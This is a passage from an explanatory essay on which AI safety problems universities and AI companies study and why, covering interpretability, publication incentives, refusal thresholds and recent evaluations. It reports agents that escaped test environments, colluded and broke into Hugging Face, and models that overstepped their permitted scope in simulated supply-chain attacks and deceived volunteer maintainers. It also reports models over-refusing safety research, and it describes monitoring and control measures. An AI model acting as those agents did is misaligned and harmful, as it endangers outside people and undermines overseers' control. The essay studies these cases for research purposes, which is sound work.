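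Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on some points. He thought that research on small changes could be useful basic science and might eventually matter for security. He also argued that how many errors a model makes often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. If he is right, many of these papers were worth writing, though not for their stated reasons.

### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

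A more recent case comes from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers use small networks called sparse autoencoders to try to break a language model's internal activity into meaningful parts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features, describes the activity at any moment using only a few of them, and approximately reconstructs the original activity from those few. Researchers can score it on how accurate the reconstruction is and how few features it uses.

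In April 2024, both main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team involved sparse autoencoders. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), published at NeurIPS that year, presented the team's new design, which scored better than earlier ones. The team also released a free set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download, noting that the cost of training a full set limited research outside industry (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). This let universities do interpretability research they might not otherwise have been able to afford. It presumably also made sparse autoencoders more attractive than methods for which nobody had released anything similar.

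But better scores didn't show that the features were useful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported an experiment on detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests, some containing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Then they tested the detectors on different requests with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

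Researchers compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns from labelled examples which direction in the model's internal activity indicates a harmful request. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't learn the training examples. A detector with about 20 features learned them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

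The sparse autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless requests were formatted differently, for example with brackets at the end, and a detector could use this as a shortcut. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, though they didn't think they were useless.

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its whole strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's earlier reliance on accuracy and the number of features as part of a significant tactical error. The new designs had smaller errors, but nobody knew how small an error had to be or what a given improvement meant in practice. The team now wants researchers to choose tasks where success would make them more confident that they are getting closer to the real goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*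 (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team has stopped trying to understand models completely and now prefers work it can check on today's systems. In its summary of the new strategy, Google DeepMind calls on researchers in industry and academia to do the same.

The new design appeared at NeurIPS, while Smith and colleagues released their negative results as informal notes because they didn't think the material was a good fit for a paper. A conference preference for improvements over failures may not explain this difference, since ICML accepted a largely negative paper on the same subject, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote. That paper found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at jobs where the autoencoders had seemed promising, such as spotting poor data.

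Once a method is popular enough, researchers can also write a good paper by showing that it doesn't work. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about their paper, Kantamneni and colleagues also warned that how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity may be a poor guide to how well it performs on tasks people care about. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data in which they knew the true features, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

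Google DeepMind's researchers don't need tenure, but they still spent much of 2024 improving scores they later found hard to interpret. So measurable scores appeal to researchers outside academia too, although publishing at conferences may also matter to them. One critic who commented on the new strategy had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, and blamed what he called a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah, one of the field's best-known researchers. If he is right, changing how conferences review papers wouldn't have helped much.

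Another commenter objected to the new strategy. He thought that people who judge research by its expected usefulness are less likely to make major discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict the consequences of mechanics before he had invented it. A third replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. The disagreement matters for universities because they are supposed to be a good place for research with no clear use yet. A student with a conference deadline may not have time for that kind of research or for carefully testing whether the work is useful.

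### Arguments for and against academic safety research

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues for doing more safety research in universities. It admits that academia is slow and bureaucratic, with races to publish and a lot of poor reviewing, but argues that peer review forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and that the feedback keeps them from building ungrounded theories. Universities also have experienced researchers who can train newcomers. In the comments, the post's author accepted that some academics would chase a measure at the expense of the real goal. He thought this was still better than the field's existing situation, where progress was hard to measure at all.

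Critics replied that academics have good reason to study current systems and to pick parts of the problem they can solve quickly. One worried that simplified problems might make alignment look easier than it is. The adversarial example papers are a fair illustration, because their problem was concrete and had a measurable answer but left out most of what real attackers do.

Another critic, Steven, pointed out that nobody can create well-defined research problems just by wishing for them. He was happy to fund particular academic projects but suspected that a university with money for a safety professorship would spend it on its professors' existing work and relabel that work as safety research.

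One commenter suggested a compromise in which the safety community would define problems for academics to solve. The precedent was ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that became a standard test, and AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto that did very well on it in 2012. Steven doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems, since much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability had come from companies. The post's author replied that university researchers had invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions.

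In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate how much academia contributes to the field. He argued that academia is so big that it could contribute a lot even if only a tiny part of its work is relevant. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. By comparison, one review of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them connected to effective altruism.

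Leech's formula for the relevant share of academic AI research is

share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable, and CS is the part of C that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share that studies short-term safety directly. SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps control much more advanced AI.

With made-up values of 90% for C, 5% for CS, 2% for S and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.65%, or about 585 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that academic work of this kind is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, so those 585 are equivalent to 117 dedicated researchers, about the same as the number in the 2019 review. If SL is only 1%, academia contributes the equivalent of about 12 dedicated researchers.

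Leech was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in his specific figures. He left out some advantages of universities, such as senior researchers, influence on policy and access to government money. He also said his formula doesn't deal very well with how often scientists solve problems they weren't trying to solve.

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, gave Leech's estimate of the relative contributions about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment probably needed people's full attention, and guessed that the dedicated safety community was doing around 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would imply a discount much larger than 80%. He also noticed that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades and described two from the safety community in a single year as more significant. Leech replied that the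 nine were just examples he happened to know.

Another commenter compared the argument to saying that because so many academics study animals, animal welfare isn't neglected. Some zoology is useful for animal welfare, but most zoologists aren't trying to improve it.

Leech expected academic work on safety to grow, and thought ordinary academic incentives, such as prestige and the habit of following leading researchers, might eventually make it much larger than the safety community's. The increase in safety papers since 2022 fits this prediction. Whether the increase has done much to prevent misalignment depends largely on SL, because so many of the papers are about false information and discrimination. Research on making chatbots truthful might help people catch a model that deliberately deceives them, but publishing three times as many papers about it would help only if the research applies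 to that problem.

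## Which safety problems AI companies study, and why

University researchers need to publish, but an AI company can pay for research and never publish it. Outsiders mostly see what companies publish, so people trying to work out what companies study usually start by counting papers.

### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues read existing research agendas, consulted experts and settled on eleven approaches to developing AI safely. They then looked for papers on these approaches by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and ran an automated keyword search of titles on a server where researchers post papers. They included a paper if one of the companies had put it on its website or employed its first author, and assigned each of the 80 papers to the approach it fitted best. The first version of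 the study missed some papers because of faulty code, so the figures below come from the corrected version of September 2024.

| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Improve how models learn from people's judgements | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain models' internal computations | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Make systems behave acceptably on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
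| Safety evaluations | Test systems for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make systems report accurately what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find new kinds of AI that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
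| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models with harmful tendencies and study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Stop a model doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. The order of the smaller categories means less because some contain very few papers, with only one on model organisms. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than any incentive that all three companies share.

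The search found no papers on multi-agent safety partly because of how it worked. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interacting agents, and its researchers had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well agents cooperate. The search missed such work if the first author worked elsewhere, if the company's website didn't link to the paper, or if the title lacked the search terms.

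### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each approach. The possible gains were a better reputation with customers and potential staff, easier compliance with regulations, and more useful products. The researchers relied on their own judgement and deliberately ignored what a company's leaders and staff might believe about AI risk.

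Human feedback does well on all three counts. RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to insult users or give advice on committing crimes, which regulators may forbid, and it makes the chatbot much better at working out what people want. But the category also includes research that won't benefit companies for years. People can't reliably judge outputs they don't understand, and this problem grows as models become more capable. One proposed solution is debate between AI systems. Another is to team a person with many copies of a trusted AI system, train a new system to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with the new system.

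Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques that already work. A company could therefore publish a lot about human feedback but do little on the part that matters most for misaligned systems, and the 39% figure doesn't separate the two kinds of work.

Companies have more mixed reasons for developing safety evaluations. Good results help a company argue that its model is safe, though bad ones may embarrass it. Laws such as the EU's AI Act also require evaluations, and Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies would rather design the tests themselves than let outsiders do it. Letting companies design them may be harmless, since their staff know technical details that outsiders don't. But the staff could also design a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass. Paying an outside firm solves only part of the problem, because a firm with easier tests might attract more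 business.

Evaluations can also help companies improve their products. To find out how dangerous a model could be, researchers have to get it to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it software for browsing the web. What they learn may help the company build better agents.

Power-seeking is a much less attractive topic to companies. An AI system seeks power when it gathers money, access or other resources because these would help with almost any goal. In 2024 the danger seemed to lie mainly in future systems, so working on it would do little for a company's reputation. Regulators would struggle to ban power-seeking because many ways of gaining power are legal. Preventing it could also make products worse. An agent that manages a supply chain has to make complicated plans and pursue its targets persistently, and the same habits could make it dangerous.

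Research on model organisms might harm the company that does it. News that the company had deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm people who didn't understand why it had done so. The results might encourage governments to regulate, and a company that knew how its products could go wrong might be more likely to lose a negligence case. Model organisms are also too simple to teach the company much about improving its products.

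These arguments are plausible, but companies often have incentives both for and against the same research. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research might hasten burdensome rules requiring companies to explain their models' decisions. But if the rules are coming anyway, a company that understands its models will have an advantage over its competitors. One could therefore find a commercial explanation for almost any pattern of research.

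Companies may also have less to fear from discussing misalignment than this analysis suggests. In *Import AI 407*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, praised Google DeepMind for being honest about the problem in its safety plan. He was puzzled that such worrying statements from across the industry weren't attracting more attention, and said some people even took them for marketing.

### Research on products already in use

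*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) included research on reducing the risks of systems that companies have already released, which Delaney and colleagues left out. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mainly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. Using keywords and then a language model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI researchers among its four authors counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

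Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% compared with 12%). Strauss and colleagues object to the kind of safety research the companies did, which increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release and largely left ethics and bias to academics.

To find papers on high-stakes uses and risks, Strauss and colleagues searched all the titles and abstracts for keywords on eight topics. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, after adjusting for shared authorship. That is 4% of everything the companies published on generative AI and 6% of what the universities published. (These are not shares of safety research, which would be much higher.)

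| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 38% |
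| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

Companies published almost as many papers on accuracy as universities, even though universities published more than twice as many papers overall. This fits the idea that companies study what makes products useful, because customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts or writes faulty code. When accuracy papers are excluded, the companies' share falls to about 3% and the universities' to about 5%. The difference is largest for medicine and misinformation, where universities published about six times as many papers as companies.

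Relative to their size, however, companies did about as much research on behaviour as universities. Neither group had a paper on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues point out that families are already suing Character.AI over such problems, claiming that its chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

The search was crude because it relied on keywords. It counted any paper with "financial" in its abstract, and fewer than one in five of the finance papers were about safety, compared with about 40% of papers across all eight topics. It would also have missed a paper on chatbots and self-harm that used none of the keywords. One of the keywords for behaviour was "reward hacking", which means gaining a high reward in training without doing the intended task and may have nothing to do with how a chatbot affects its users. The 4% and 6% are therefore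 evidence that these topics get little attention, but they are only rough estimates of how much.

Strauss and colleagues say companies publish little on most of these topics because of commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely catastrophes. A company's logs might contain evidence that its chatbot is biased or manipulative, and publishing that evidence could help people sue. Universities had no chatbots to protect, but they also published little on them, partly because companies don't share their logs. Outside researchers rely on a few public collections of conversations and on incidents reported in the press, so companies' incentive to keep quiet also limits academic research.

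The companies' choices may influence academics in another way. Their papers received 78 citations each on average, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

### Research that companies keep to themselves

Companies have some good reasons not to publish safety research. Publishing work on making models robust might help attackers get round the defences, so Delaney and colleagues think companies do more of this work than they publish. A safety technique might also improve a company's products, and publishing it would then help competitors. Some researchers also don't want to spend time writing a paper.

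Other reasons are harder to defend. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025).

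According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the scientists also claimed that managers refused to release papers that revealed sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or made Gemini look worse than its competitors. They said managers blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems because publishing them might seem hostile. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer for a researcher". DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

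The blocked papers on weaknesses matter most here because finding weaknesses is safety research. It is harder to tell how much the policy reduced the total number of papers DeepMind published. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's publications on generative AI fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, but such publications also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where DeepMind's rules didn't apply.

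OpenAI has had similar disputes. Tom Cunningham left its economic research team in September 2025 after writing to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a report in *Wired*, whose anonymous sources said OpenAI had grown wary of publishing findings about job losses. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesman denied that OpenAI had suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work.

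In 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for very capable AI, left the company and said it had become hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff elsewhere. It also noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

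People who leave a company in frustration aren't a fair sample of its researchers. The OpenAI disputes were about economics and policy, so they don't show that the company has hidden technical findings about its models. Still, in most of these cases, researchers ran into difficulty over work that could embarrass the company. If technical research gets the same treatment, published papers will make AI systems look somewhat safer than the companies' researchers know them to be.

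### How the forecasts turned out

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected AI companies to do somewhat more work on honesty, unlearning and power-seeking, and on control if researchers outside the companies showed that it was promising. They didn't expect companies to become much more interested in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design.

Two years later, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from their isolated environments, shared information with one another against the rules, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's response, part of which contradicts the forecast about multi-agent safety. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. During the break-in,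 one agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's computers but did so after another agent told it to.

The forecast rested partly on the difficulty of assigning blame when two companies' systems interact badly, since each company can blame the other. In this case all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it could not blame another company. OpenAI also sells systems in which agents work together, and it believes that training models for this taught them to communicate when they weren't supposed to. The forecast may still hold for harm caused by interactions between different companies' systems.

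The forecast about control was more accurate. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan already included such defences. After the incident, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory whenever its more capable models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

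OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a large commitment to preventing harm from misaligned models, and a count of research papers would not include it.

OpenAI could have had some of this protection earlier. It was already monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. Those evaluations also lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In later tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

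Delaney and colleagues had also predicted that companies would work more on power-seeking if their models started doing it. The agents at OpenAI gathered passwords and administrator access, and some stopped working on their own tasks to collect things that might be useful to the group. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI is now expanding its use of training that rewards agents for recognising an impossible task and stopping or asking for help.

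In 2024 this kind of restraint looked like a commercial disadvantage, because persistence is useful. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had its own reasons to want restraint. The agents' activity had caused a failure in an internal service, the break-in hadn't improved their test scores, and the additional security work then delayed other research. In this case misalignment was already costing the company money, so reducing it helped the business as well as the public.

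The incident is less informative about the other two forecasts. OpenAI's response adds protection around the same kind of model but doesn't include a search for safer kinds, which fits the forecast about safety by design. Delaney and colleagues had named Anthropic, where researchers pioneered the use of model organisms, as a possible exception to their forecast about that method. Some of the reasons they gave for companies to avoid it also seem weaker now. Refusing to build a misbehaving model does less to protect a company's reputation when one of its ordinary models has misbehaved in public. OpenAI published a long account of what its agents did, including extracts from their reasoning, though Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

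### Slowing down to work on safety

OpenAI also slowed its development of new models. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and at the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The break-in was only one cause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also found that Astra, which played no part in the break-in, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development when a model reached that level. So a promise made when it required little sacrifice may have influenced what the company did once pausing required a large one.

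Companies don't always keep such promises. Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic explained the withdrawal by pointing to what would happen if one developer paused.

After OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently found that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Customers want all three anyway, so the move is clearer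 evidence that Anthropic was willing to delay new products than that it had become more interested in misalignment.

Much of the new alignment training at OpenAI targets what went wrong in July: cheating on tests, obeying other agents and drifting from the assigned task. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may be different, and says its priority is still to find methods that work against unfamiliar problems. Its monitors do well on the July incident partly because the agents wrote down their plans. A deceptively aligned model might not write down its plans, although the detectors that check a model's internal activity could conceivably help.

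The effort seems to have changed how OpenAI's models behave, at least in the company's own tests. In one, researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But in the supply-chain simulations described earlier, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope. A perfect score on a company's test is weak evidence about how the model will behave elsewhere, though these results don't mean that OpenAI made its own test too easy, since the two tests set different tasks.

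OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra presumably cost much more than funding a few papers. But customers would notice and dislike a model that continues without their permission, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix this behavior before release.

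## Brand safety and the refusal of harmful requests

AI companies had commercial reasons to work on refusals from the start. If a chatbot on a bank's website insults a customer or jokes about his debts, a screenshot could be in the newspapers that afternoon, and the bank will probably look for another supplier. Preventing such outputs is called brand safety, a term from advertising, where it means keeping a firm's adverts away from offensive material.

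### Microsoft's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name, and insulted or threatened some users. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and soon limited users to five questions per conversation.

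Roose had steered the chatbot towards strange subjects, but neither he nor Microsoft wanted a declaration of love. The episode therefore looked a bit like misalignment, although it's doubtful that Sydney had any lasting aims. Microsoft's limit made the behaviour rarer, which was enough for a company launching a search engine, but a researcher who wanted to know why the model threatened people would have learned very little from it.

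A company can use the same methods to stop a chatbot from telling cruel jokes and to stop it from helping someone make a nerve agent. An occasional cruel joke mostly loses the company customers, which it can tolerate. Someone making a nerve agent may need to succeed only once, and could kill people who have never used the product. Damage to the company's reputation is also a poor measure of how often its chatbot helps with weapons, because people may never find out which chatbot an attacker used.

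### How developers make a model refuse

Developers start with a written policy on what the model should refuse. It might forbid instructions for making explosives but allow questions about the history of mining. They then collect examples of requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer.

Developers then train the model on the examples. In RLHF, raters give a refusal a high rating if the policy forbids the request. Rating replies takes many people, so developers also use AI systems as raters. Delaney and colleagues describe one version, Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against a fixed list of written principles.

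Developers can also add a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or replies and blocks those that look dangerous, even if the model itself doesn't refuse. They can make it stricter without retraining the model.

Developers count both the harmful requests that a model answers and the harmless ones that it refuses. They have to repeat these counts because people keep looking for ways around the refusals. OpenAI retested Astra on tricks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing, and used automated attackers to look for new weaknesses.

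### An example with 2,000 requests

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100.

| Risk score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 600 | 10 |
| 60 to 79 | 250 | 20 |
| 40 to 59 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 to 39 | 30 | 120 |
| 0 to 19 | 20 | 800 |

The developer has to choose a threshold, and the system refuses every request that scores at or above it. With a threshold of 60, the system refuses 600 + 250 = 850 harmful requests and answers the other 150, an error rate of 15%. It also refuses 10 + 20 = 30 harmless requests, an error rate of 3%.

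| Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 1% |
| 60 | 15% | 3% |
| 40 | 5% | 8% |
| 20 | 2% | 20% |

Each stricter threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and the tradeoff gets worse. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 stops 100 more harmful requests and blocks 50 more harmless ones. Lowering it from 40 to 20 stops only 30 more harmful requests and blocks another 120 harmless ones.

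Harmful requests are much rarer in real use. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. Going from 60 to 40 still stops 100 more harmful requests, but now it also blocks about 50,000 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is at least 500 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. For the step from 40 to 20, it has to be about 4,000 times as bad.

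Answering a request for a cruel joke is probably not 500 times as bad as refusing a harmless question, so a company concerned with brand safety should not lower its refusal threshold below 60. Helping someone make a nerve agent is far more than 4,000 times as bad, so the threshold for requests about chemical weapons should be 20 or lower. A single refusal rate for all harmful requests hides this difference, because a model that answers 5% of 1,000 such requests might be telling 50 cruel jokes or giving 50 people help with weapons.

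Developers can refuse more requests from some users than from others. For example, OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If the flags are accurate, this stops more harmful requests without inconveniencing everyone else.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal often happens because a harmless request contains an alarming word. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, but a badly trained model may refuse because of the word "kill". Paul Röttger and colleagues included questions like this in XSTest, a 2023 benchmark of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 similar requests that are harmful. When they tested Meta's Llama 2, it completely refused more than a third of the harmless requests. Without Meta's usual safety instructions, it refused fewer than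 half as many.

OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is a benchmark of about 80,000 harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. They found that models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. It's therefore easy to make a model look safe by reporting only how often it refuses harmful requests.

Refusal rates on these benchmarks overstate how often models refuse ordinary users, because most people's questions don't sound dangerous. Both benchmarks are also public, so developers could train a model to do well on them without making it better at judging unfamiliar requests.

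Over-refusal can hinder safety research itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in research relevant to safety. A researcher who needs help building a model organism may have to make requests that would look alarming from anyone else.

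These benchmarks also do not measure the harm done when the policy itself is too strict. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw. Security staff use these to persuade a supplier that a flaw is serious. If the policy forbids them, a refusal counts as a success, even when the person asking is trying to fix the software. OpenAI gives a limited group fuller access, which reduces the harm to defenders in that group.

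### When nobody asks for harm

In all these tests, the model decides whether to answer a request. They don't cover an agent that accepts a harmless request and then does something harmful to complete it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says this is harder to test because researchers have to find out both what a model can do and what it will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

In September 2026 AISI published the results of such a test. Its researchers placed models in simulated hacking competitions and gave each model a target it was allowed to attack. The model usually began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and what looked like accidental access to the internet. Other AI models made up the results of its commands, so it couldn't affect any real computers. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* explains that the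 researchers switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to see what the model itself would do. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra attacked software outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a typical attack, Astra found free software that its target seemed to use and tried to get malicious code into it, sometimes creating fake identities to deceive the volunteers who maintained it. Astra was much better than Sol at refusing forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's tests, but worse at staying within its limits in these runs.

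The researchers wrote scenarios that were likely to bring the behaviour out, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary work. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers clarified the instructions by adding a sentence that put everything not listed out of scope.

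In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. In reply it always got the same automatic instruction to use its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking first presumably makes an agent easier to supervise, but only if a person answers the requests.

The main doubt about these results is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. It often raised the possibility in its reasoning, sometimes to justify attacking. But it also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and the instructions applied either way.

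OpenAI's own figures give a very different impression, as with its test based on the July evaluation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's launch announcement, which reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

### Knowing that an attack is wrong

A model that recognises harmful requests may not recognise when its own plan is harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this after Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during one of AISI's evaluations. The model had claimed that the project's maintainer was simulated.

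The researchers took Mythos 5's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 details suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation. When asked, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once the summary had about four of these details. In the simulation, it still attacked in every run they observed with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

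Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The researchers suspect that Mythos 5's training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't have the training details they would need to check.

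Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in the simulated hacking competitions. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
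| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

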